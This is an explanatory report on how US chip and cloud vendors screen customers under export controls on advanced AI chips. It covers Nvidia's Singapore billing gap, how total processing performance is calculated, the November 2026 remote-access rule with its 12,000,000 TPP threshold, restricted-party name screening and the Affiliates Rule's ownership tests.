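# How US chip and cloud vendors screen their customers under export controls

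## Why chip and cloud vendors must know who their end users are

US export controls limit who may obtain the most advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. China is the main target. The limits depend on the destination, the buyer and the intended use, so a company that sells these chips, builds them into servers or rents out their computing power has to find out who its customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the product. These checks are called "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. BIS says advanced chips could be used for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. *Key US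 Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), lists nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare among the uses that concern the agency.

### From the chip designer to the end user

The end user is the person or organization that ultimately uses a chip or its computing power. Several companies usually stand between the end user and the chip's designer. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells most of its chips to computer makers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that these companies combine the chips with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centers or cloud providers (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). A distributor may handle the machine on the way. The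 data center operator may then keep it for its own work or rent it to a tenant, which may in turn run a service for its own users.

When a chip passes through a server maker and a distributor to a data center operator that rents it out, each company can identify its own customer but depends on that customer's word about everyone further along. Nvidia sees the server maker's order, the billing address and the delivery address, which may be a factory. The server maker sees the distributor that ordered the machine, and perhaps the name of a data center on a form. The distributor knows the buyer and the delivery address, but not whether anyone ever plugs the machine in. Huang told the senators that servers often sit in their boxes at data centers for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. The operator sees much more of its tenant, including the account, the means of payment, the network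 addresses from which people log in, and how hard the chips are working. It does not normally see what the tenant is computing, or for whom. Only the tenant deals directly with the end user, and a tenant fronting for someone else has a strong reason to hide it.

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for the fiscal year that ended on January 26, 2025, distinguishes direct customers, such as server makers, distributors and system integrators, from indirect customers, who buy through them and include cloud providers, enterprises and public bodies. Nvidia can only estimate its sales to indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It estimated that one indirect customer accounted for 10% or more of its revenue that year, or at least $13 billion.

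The chain is sometimes shorter. A year later, Nvidia counted some cloud providers and AI developers among its direct customers in a note to its accounts, *Segment Information* (2026). The same note adds "Neocloud builders" to the indirect customers. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. They make the last links of the chain matter more, because a foreign user can rent a chip without taking delivery of it. Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

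### What the Singapore figures show

Nvidia's Singapore billing was for a time the best-known sign of trouble in this chain. NBC Miami's *Nvidia's unofficial exports to China face scrutiny after arrest of silicon smugglers* (2025) reports that Nvidia billed about 18% of its fiscal 2025 revenue, or about $24 billion, to customers in Singapore, while its shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue. At least $21 billion of goods billed to Singapore therefore went somewhere else. Fortune (2025) reported a wider gap for the quarter from August to October 2024. Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, Tan See Leng, told lawmakers that Nvidia had attributed 22% of its sales to the country but physically delivered less than 1% of them there.

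The figures don't prove that chips were smuggled to China, though many observers suspected it, especially after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released a strong model in January 2025. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore "to centralize invoicing", and Singapore's government agreed. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) notes that large American and European companies have significant operations there. Nvidia knew where it had shipped the goods, since it published the second percentage, but its own books didn't show where they went after the first delivery. Soon afterwards Singapore detained three people on charges of misrepresenting the final destination of servers that had gone to Malaysia, and its law minister publicly asked whether the servers had stayed there.

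Later in 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and recalculated earlier years the same way. As a result, there are two sets of revenue figures for fiscal 2025. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts, gives the figures by billing address, and Nvidia's later note gives them by headquarters.

| Nvidia revenue, fiscal 2025 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
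|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

In the second version, Singapore's revenue nearly disappears and China's grows by almost $8 billion. Companies headquartered in China or Hong Kong were therefore billed for at least that much in other countries. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke the law, since Nvidia could legally sell some of its products to Chinese companies. But a seller that checked only billing addresses would have missed those customers. Nvidia also warns that the end customer and the shipping location may be somewhere other than the customer's headquarters. It estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwanese customers,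 many of them server makers, came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

### The legal terms

The EAR distinguish three ways in which a product can change hands. An export is a shipment out of the United States, for example when a distributor in California sends a server to Singapore. If the Singapore buyer sends the server on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a case in which a European company's Chinese subsidiary passed chipmaking items to a restricted factory in China, so the items crossed no border. The company reached a $1.5 million settlement with BIS in January 2026. The EAR can also apply to a product that has never been in the United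 States, because the "foreign direct product" rules cover many goods that companies make abroad with US technology.

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. Whether a seller needs one generally depends on the item's technical classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. Since November 2026, for instance, companies have needed a license to export advanced AI chips to Malaysia.

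Much of the screening depends on two lists. One is Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on it, so a US seller needs a license to send a top AI chip to a university in Beijing. Several of the chip rules also apply to a company anywhere in the world if it, or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership), has its headquarters in a D:5 country. A data center in Malaysia may therefore count as Chinese because an owner two or three companies up is headquartered in China.

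The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports require a license, which BIS often refuses. In July 2025, an American maker of chip-design software agreed to pay $140 million in penalties and forfeitures for exports to a Chinese organization on the list. Morgan Lewis describes the ban on unlicensed dealings with listed parties as a matter of strict liability, which means a seller can violate it without knowing that the buyer is listed.

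### "Knowledge"

Other rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which the EAR have defined since 1996 to include actual knowledge, "reason to know" and "an awareness of a high probability". BIS can infer such awareness from red flags, which are facts about a transaction that should make a seller ask more questions before going ahead. For example, if a company orders 500 AI servers and cannot say which building has the electricity to run them, a seller that ships without asking more questions may later be found to have had "knowledge" of a violation, even if nobody told the seller about it. According to Morgan Lewis, the $140 million software settlement was the first that BIS based on reason to know and awareness of a high probability.

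General Prohibition 10, a provision of the export controls, bars anyone from selling, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A bank that lends against a shipment of servers can break this rule, as can a data center that switches them on. A company that did not know about a violation is protected only if it had no good reason to suspect one, so careful vendors ask questions and keep records of the answers.

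Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's public statements show how far a chipmaker's beliefs can differ from what happens to its chips. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of diversion, the movement of a product to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted. On December 3, 2026 he told the Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgment that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer".

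Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of misleading the public with earlier denials. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not lied, because he had believed that Megaspeed, a large customer based in Singapore, was not diverting chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after his first denial, when Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some of the boxes. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating.

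Both of Huang's statements may have been sincere, because a company that sees only its direct customers will find little evidence of what happens further down the supply chain. But his written defense was that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them or would do so. The EAR set a stricter test, which also covered sellers that had reason to know of a diversion but did not believe it.

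### Blocklists, whitelists and what KYC takes from banking

The Entity List is a blocklist, so a seller may deal with anyone who is not on it unless another rule forbids it. Companies keep blocklists too. After the trouble with the boxes, Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. With a whitelist, a government or vendor approves certain customers in advance and either refuses everyone else or checks them further.

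A blocklist lets through any company whose name is new, and forming a new company costs little. In one smuggling case that Morrison Foerster describes, the California company at the center of the charges was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips in question, so no blocklist could have contained its name. A whitelist would have stopped that company, but it would also have stopped every honest startup that had not yet applied to be listed.

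KYC is an attempt to judge customers who are on neither list. Banks identify the person or company opening an account, find out who owns or controls it, estimate what business to expect, and then watch for payments that do not fit. Chip and cloud vendors have adopted these steps and apply them to computing instead of money. The EAR also use the phrase, in a supplement titled "BIS's 'Know Your Customer' Guidance and Red Flags".

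The comparison with banks suits cloud companies better than chipmakers. A bank holds its customer's account and sees each payment, and a cloud company similarly hosts its customers on its own machines every day. A chipmaker can see little after delivery unless it inspects the site or the chip sends back data. The law firm Morgan Lewis adds that data center operators are neither police nor financial institutions, and it expects many of their judgments about customers to be wrong.

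### How the rules developed

- In October 2022 BIS greatly expanded the license requirements for AI chips, above all for China and for companies with headquarters there.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended controls on AI chips to the whole world.
- In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule and would rescind it.
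- On January 13, 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for certain older AI chips bound for China with case-by-case review, on conditions that include customer screening.
- In November 2026 BIS issued a rule against evading the controls through remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them; the rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports.

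The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (January 2025) was policy for about four months, but its influence has lasted longer. Morgan Lewis compares it to wartime rationing. The rule exempted companies in a group of allied countries if their ultimate parents were also headquartered in the group. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to sign a certificate promising not to transfer the chips to companies outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to such companies for training the most powerful AI models.

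A second exemption covered small orders from most other countries. It allowed each buyer 26.9 million units a year of total processing performance, the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. That is roughly 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Larger buyers needed a license or a place on a government whitelist of "validated end users". The rule also added a red flag for cloud companies. A provider that helped a customer from outside the allied group train one of the most powerful models was to ask whether the customer meant to take the finished model abroad.

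Lawyers describe the rule's current status differently. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS rescinded it, while Morgan Lewis noted on February 24, 2026 that it was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, unenforced, and that this or a later administration could start to apply it. Meanwhile, the government has brought back many of the rule's checks one deal at a time. It promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chip licenses to certain Middle Eastern countries, and the January 2026 China rule makes approval depend, among other things, on whether the buyer screens its own customers.

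## Deciding whether a sale or rental needs a license

Before a vendor looks into a customer's background, it has to determine whether the chip, the destination, the location of the customer's headquarters or the planned use requires a license. Any one of these can be enough. For example, shipping AI chips to Japan does not in itself require a license, but the seller needs one if the Japanese buyer belongs to a company in Shanghai. Since November 2026, the seller may also need one if the buyer plans to rent the chips to such a company. The Entity List adds license requirements for the parties it names.

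The November date comes from a 132-page interim final rule that changed how destination and use affect whether a license is needed. An interim final rule has legal force at once, and the agency collects comments afterwards, in this case until January 19, 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority to skip the usual notice and comment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that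 BIS did not write.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI". A footnote attributes the change to an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The new term does not create a new class of chip or model.

### Which chip

The EAR sort products by classification number. AI chips come under 3A090, and servers and other computers that contain them come under 4A090. Numbers ending in ".z" cover products that belong mainly to another class, such as encryption equipment, but contain an AI chip or match its performance.

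A chip's place in 3A090 depends mostly on its total processing performance (TPP), which the EAR define with a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed the manufacturer advertises. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length makes the speeds comparable. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

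Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in the most powerful version, gives a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The EAR count only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The data sheet for Nvidia's GB200 rack, which holds 72 newer chips, gives 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the whole rack with sparsity. Each chip therefore manages 5,000 trillion without it, for a TPP of 40,000. (Nvidia also uses the name GB200 for a module with two of these chips on it. The figures here are for single chips.)

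A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest part of 3A090, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can fall into the same part if its performance per square millimeter is high enough. BIS also uses TPP to decide how to treat an application. The case-by-case review it introduced in January 2026 for chips bound for China is open only to chips below 21,000 TPP. The H100 is below that limit, as is its successor, the H200, but the GB200 is above it.

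### Which country, and whose headquarters

Shipping to China or any other country in Group D:5 requires a license because of the destination alone. The same is true of Group D:1, which BIS treats as a national security concern, and Group D:4, where the concern is missile technology. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have long been in D:4. The November rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement, so a later administration can no longer simply start enforcing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the older requirements for the three groups are back in force.

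The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status for the country in the export control system, and it may put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List.

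A large exclusion from the requirement for the five countries lets a company receive chips there without a license if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In return, according to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips has to report to BIS, and Stan gives the interval as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling its data centers in Malaysia, while a Malaysian telephone company ordering the same servers has to wait for its supplier to get a license. A German cloud company with a site in Singapore also has to wait, even though Germany is an ally, because the exclusion depends on American headquarters.

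A sale can also need a license because of where the buyer is headquartered, even if the destination country raises no problem. The existing control covers companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, so a seller already needed a license before November 2026 to equip a Chinese cloud company's data center in Frankfurt. But a Chinese company could avoid this control by renting chips in someone else's data center.

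### The control on data centers that serve Chinese companies

The new end-use control, in § 744.24 of the EAR, is meant to close that route. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives a D:5 or Macau company access to a "significant" volume of computing power. Significant means an aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' TPP, of more than 12,000,000. Like the headquarters control, this control depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is based, and BIS expects sellers and data centers to trace indirect ownership. BIS will review applications case by case, so a license is possible.

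The new control concerns data centers that are outside the arms-embargoed countries, in places such as Japan or Norway, but have customers from the embargoed countries. Johnson describes it as covering data centers in the embargoed countries themselves, but chips bound for those countries already needed a license.

The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a reseller between the data center and the Chinese user doesn't change whether a license is necessary, though it may greatly affect what the seller knows. Morrison Foerster points out several other features that widen the control. One is that it has no *de minimis* allowance, which normally exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR if US parts make up only a small share of its value. A server maker in Taiwan therefore cannot escape the rule by building a few US chips into an expensive machine.

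The threshold can also apply to several sites at once. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 400 H100s for Chinese customers in Osaka and another 400 in Nagoya would be below the threshold at each site but above it if the two were linked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites together, and to consider keeping the machines that serve D:5 and Macau customers separate from the rest.

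A later change of use can also require a license. If an operator buys chips for European customers and two years later gives a large block of them to a Chinese developer, the change counts as an in-country transfer and needs a license. The data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the license, even if they had no part in the original sale. Whether the company that sold the chips needed a license for the sale depends on what it knew, or had reason to know, at the time.

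### What the threshold means in chips

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them fall just under the 12,000,000 threshold and 758 just over it. Each GB200 chip has a TPP of 40,000, so 300 reach the threshold exactly and 301 exceed it. Four full GB200 racks hold 288 chips, or 11,520,000 TPP, so a data center could rent four racks to a Chinese company without a license under this control, but could not add a fifth.

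That is a small part of a large AI data center, but it is enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same TPP but slower links between chips. At the same efficiency, 757 H100s would finish in about five months, while DeepSeek's 2,048 chips took less than two. The threshold would slow a developer with DeepSeek's methods but not stop it, and the delay would matter more for today's larger models.

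TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time but not how long the customer keeps it. A Chinese developer can rent 700 H100s for a week or for three years with the same result under § 744.24. It could also rent 700 from each of several unconnected operators, keeping each rental below the threshold. Training one model across separate sites is hard because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running a finished model for many users is much easier to divide up.

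An imaginary operator in Osaka shows how the count works. Its owners are Japanese and it rents out 1,800 H100s to three tenants.

| Tenant | Ultimate parent's headquarters | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | Nagoya, Japan | 1,000 | 15,832,000 |
| AI developer registered in Singapore | Shenzhen, China | 500 | 7,916,000 |
| Online retailer | Hangzhou, China | 300 | 4,749,600 |

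The carmaker rents the most computing power, but none of it counts, because the company and all its parent companies are Japanese. The AI developer counts as Chinese even though it is registered in Singapore. Neither Chinese tenant rents more than 12,000,000 by itself, but together they rent 12,665,600.

BIS's explanation doesn't make it entirely clear whether the operator has to add its tenants' computing power together. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to computing power for "companies". Under the first wording, each tenant might have its own allowance, and the Osaka operator would need no license. Under the second, the allowance would belong to the data center, and the operator would exceed it by the equivalent of 42 chips. An operator that wants to be safe will combine the tenants' totals, since the rule is meant to limit what a data center supplies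 to companies from these countries. The question is also worth raising with BIS before the comment period closes.

The retailer's chips may not count toward the Chinese total, because the license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show each person. BIS says recommendation does not pose the same threat to national security as training advanced models. If the retailer uses its 300 chips for nothing else, the Chinese total drops to 7,916,000 and the operator is well below the threshold. But the exemption depends on how the chips are used, so the operator has to know that the retailer is not also training a language model on them, which is hard to tell from outside.

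Whether a license is needed can change without any new delivery of chips. If the AI developer rents 300 more chips, it will have 800, which is over the threshold even if the retailer is exempt. If a Chinese group buys the carmaker, another 1,000 chips count immediately. An operator that checks its tenants only when they sign could miss both changes.

### Services that were already running

If a data center was already providing computing power above the threshold to D:5 or Macau companies when BIS published the rule, it has 90 days, from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so the operator depends on how fast BIS processes the application. A separate clause gives 30 days to qualifying shipments that were already on their way.

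An operator that carries on without a license will "face future export restrictions". Violations of the EAR normally lead to fines or prosecution, but here BIS threatens to cut off the operator's supply of new chips. This is probably because the EAR control the movement and use of goods, and a service that continues as before involves no new export, reexport or transfer for BIS to penalize. Losing access to the next generation of chips could be worse than a fine for a data center that plans to grow, but the threat matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs and does little business in the United States.

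### Data centers inside the United States

The rule is ambiguous about whether a data center in Virginia needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing. In explaining § 744.24, BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", and in its sentence on the 90 days it refers to "any data center", so Stan reports that the license requirement applies to data centers anywhere. But elsewhere in the same document BIS writes of "overseas data centers" and "foreign data centers", and in its announcement it says the aim is to prevent evasion through data centers "in third countries".

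The narrower reading is stronger because the control covers only exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An American company that buys chips from an American server maker and installs them in Virginia exports nothing. A change of tenant there is not an in-country transfer, which has to take place abroad, and a delivery to Virginia from a factory in Taiwan is not a reexport. On this reading, "wherever located" means any country outside the United States, including its closest allies.

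If that is right, the rule has an odd gap. A Chinese company that needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Osaka could rent them in Virginia without one, subject to the Entity List and the older controls on weapons and military intelligence uses. The stated danger is that Chinese companies will train advanced models, which they can do from either place, though the distinction may have some logic because American authorities can inspect a site and question its staff much more easily in Virginia than in Japan. Operators with sites in the US and abroad also need to ask BIS whether American machines count toward the threshold when a network links them to foreign ones.

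### Renting before November 2026

The rule addresses rentals through controls on the chips because BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a similar position on software. A company that hosted commercial software on a US server did not export it when foreigners used it over a network, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, license keys or controlled technology. In all these cases, the user gets the results of the computing but the controlled item does not move.

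Wiley concludes that before the November rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to users in restricted places, where the chips themselves could not be shipped without a license. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a license if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for Chinese parties for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence purposes. Ordinary commercial training remained outside the controls. The November rule leaves the old opinions in place, though Wiley thinks it narrows them considerably. The rental itself is still not an export, but a license is needed to ship a chip to a data center that will rent it to users in restricted places, or to start renting it to them later.

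The rule also contains statements about the legality of data centers that already gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". The old opinions are the clearest reason to doubt any suggestion that such arrangements were always illegal. BIS had twice told companies that renting was not an export, and they built data centers and signed contracts on that understanding.

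BIS's own description of the rule also supports the companies. BIS calls the restrictions "new" and a "logical extension of existing controls", and it would not have needed to extend those controls if they had already covered these rentals. Supporters of the rule in Congress have used similar language. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, on "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", and a loophole is a way of avoiding a law without breaking it.

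There is still an argument that a sale needs a license when the buyer plans to rent the chips to a Chinese customer. In explaining the rule, BIS writes that a license is already necessary to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips in 2025, kept them in its own building and rented them all to a single Chinese developer that had asked for them in advance. BIS could say that the chips were "for" the developer from the start, so the original sale needed a license. The argument is much weaker for a general cloud company that bought its chips first and found Chinese customers later.

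The dispute matters to companies beyond the original seller. If the sale was a violation, a lender or maintenance contractor in Malaysia that knows of it could break General Prohibition 10, and a license under the new rule might not cure the earlier violation. Such companies would then have to investigate sales that everyone involved had thought were legal. If the old arrangements were lawful, the operator only has to obtain a license by February or reduce what it rents to Chinese companies.

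### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS control remote access directly, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. House passage alone does not change the law, and the November rule still works through shipments and transfers of chips.

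Power over remote access would matter most in the cases that the rule handles awkwardly. BIS could require a license to rent out a chip in Virginia, where there is no export to regulate. It could also penalize an operator for continuing an unlicensed service, instead of threatening its future supplies. The bill itself would not require a license for any rental, because BIS would first have to write rules setting the thresholds and exemptions. Unless Congress made the bill retroactive, it would also not resolve the dispute over data centers that were renting to Chinese companies before November 2026.

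## Establishing who the customer is and who owns it

In the Osaka example, one tenant was registered in Singapore but its ultimate parent was in Shenzhen, and the license question depended partly on the parent's location. The tenant's order form might not mention Shenzhen, so an operator or chip seller has to trace the ownership itself, starting with the customer's own papers and working up through its owners.

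### Registration documents

The seller first confirms that the customer exists and is the company it claims to be. It asks for the certificate of incorporation, the registration and tax numbers, the registered address, and the names of the directors and shareholders. Certificates are easy to forge, so a careful seller also gets the company's entry directly from the official register. Singapore's register sells profiles listing a company's officers and shareholders. Britain's is free to search and also lists people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes. The British Virgin Islands, home to many holding companies, discloses much less to outsiders.

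A genuine registration number does not prove that the person placing the order works for that company. The seller can check by calling the company on a phone number found somewhere other than the order. Company registers also usually list only direct shareholders, which may themselves be companies whose owners are listed in another country's register or in none.

### Screening names against the government's lists

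The seller then compares the names it has collected with the US government's lists of restricted parties. *How to Screen Foreign Buyers*, a guide from the US export credit agency EXIM, recommends the Consolidated Screening List, a free database that combines 13 lists, including the Entity List, from three federal agencies. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration runs the database and updates it daily, but each agency is responsible for supplying its own changes.

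Sellers need to screen intermediaries as well as the buyer. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), which the agency last updated in November 2025, a seller also needs a license if a listed company acts as purchasing agent or freight forwarder. In a screening guide for its own sites, the Department of Energy tells staff to enter full names, aliases, "doing business as" names and complete addresses without abbreviations, plus the date of birth and nationality of individuals. If an order involves both a company and a person, staff should screen each separately.

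The guide also tells staff to keep "fuzzy" search switched on, which finds names that resemble the one entered and scores how close they are. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US financial sanctions, has a similar tool. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that the tool compares the spelling and sound of names, but applies fuzzy matching only to the name field. Commercial screening programs let the user choose the score at which a person must review a match. Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, a help page for one such program, reports that most customers choose 80%.

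A simple version of the scoring illustrates the uses and limits of a threshold. It counts the letters and spaces that have to change to turn one name into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from 100%. In a hypothetical example, the Entity List contains a company called Baisong Computing, and three customers apply.

| Customer's name | Relation to the listed company | Changes | Score |
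|---|---|---|---|
| Bai Song Computing | The same company | 1 | 94% |
| Baihong Computing | An unrelated company | 1 | 94% |
| White Pine Computing | The same company, with its Chinese name translated | 8 | 60% |

At a threshold of 80%, the program flags an innocent company and misses a listed one. Lowering the threshold to 60% would catch White Pine, but it would also flag many more unrelated companies, because every name ending in "Computing" already has ten matching characters. Real programs are more sophisticated and may give common words less weight or store known aliases, but comparing spellings can't reveal that *baisong* means "white pine". A seller can reduce the risk of missing a listed company by asking for the company's name in its original script and searching for that too.

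### Resolving a near match

BIS treats a near match as a red flag and recommends comparing other facts about the two companies, such as their addresses, officers, business activities and contact information. If Baihong Computing has a different address, different directors and a ten-year history in another line of business, the seller can clear the company and record the reasons. If the directors are the same, a different spelling of the name is weak evidence that the companies are separate.

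Sellers need to compare addresses separately, and BIS gives several imaginary examples from Hong Kong. "Suite 3, 4/F" and "Room 03, 4th Floor" at the same street number are a match, as are "Queens Road East" and "Queens Street East" if the rest of the address agrees. A missing building name doesn't matter if the remaining details identify the place. When a seller cannot confidently rule out a match, BIS tells it to assume that the addresses match.

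A customer may also share an address with a listed company without being the same company. The seller then has to verify that the two are separate and that the customer does not plan to pass the goods to the listed company. BIS has put certain addresses on the Entity List as "Addresses with High Diversion Risk", and a license requirement applies to any purchaser, consignee or end user there, even one that is separate from any listed company. A listed company's restrictions apply wherever it operates, so it cannot avoid them by moving.

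### Tracing owners and directors

Name screening finds a listed company only if the company appears in the transaction, so the seller also has to look for listed companies among the customer's owners. The seller records each shareholder and its percentage stake, then does the same for every shareholder that is itself a company, until it reaches individuals, a government or a company with widely scattered shareholders. It then screens all these names and those of the directors. The seller can compare the resulting ownership chart with what the customer has told it.

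A parent company's consolidated accounts, which combine the finances of the whole group, often list its subsidiaries, but private companies may publish nothing comparable. A seller can ask the customer for its shareholder register and a signed statement of who owns it, but a customer with something to hide is the least reliable source. Sellers therefore often subscribe to commercial databases that compile ownership information from many registers. These save time but don't include owners that no register has recorded.

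Until September 2025, a listed company's separately incorporated subsidiaries did not automatically share its restrictions. If the company formed a new subsidiary, sellers could deal with it until BIS added it to the list, unless they had reason to think the goods were meant for the parent. BIS therefore had to keep adding new subsidiaries to the list.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS tried to end this race with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025) extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. OFAC has long used the same percentage for financial sanctions, so BIS expected many companies to already have suitable procedures.

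The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners, including those on a separate list of military end users and some parties under OFAC sanctions. The strictest restrictions on any of these owners then apply to the company, however small that owner's stake. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Introduces New Affiliates Rule* gives the example of a company owned 2% by an Entity List party and 48% by a listed military end user. Together they own 50%, and the 2% stake makes the company subject to the stricter Entity List terms.

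The arithmetic for indirect ownership is easy to get wrong. Suppose a listed company, A, owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C. Multiplying the stakes gives A an interest of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% in C, which seems to put C below the threshold. But the Affiliates Rule does not multiply. It tests one link at a time:

1. A owns at least 50% of B, so B is subject to A's restrictions.
2. B, now a restricted company itself, owns at least 50% of C, so C is subject to them too.

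The rule therefore covers C. Baker McKenzie quotes BIS's answer to a similar question, in which A owns half of B and B owns half of C. BIS confirms that the license requirement applies to C, though A's multiplied stake is 25%. In a chain where each company owns 60% of the next, the fifth company below A would also be covered, though A's multiplied stake would be below 8%. By contrast, if A owned 49% of B and B owned all of C, neither B nor C would be covered, though A's multiplied stake in C would be 49%.

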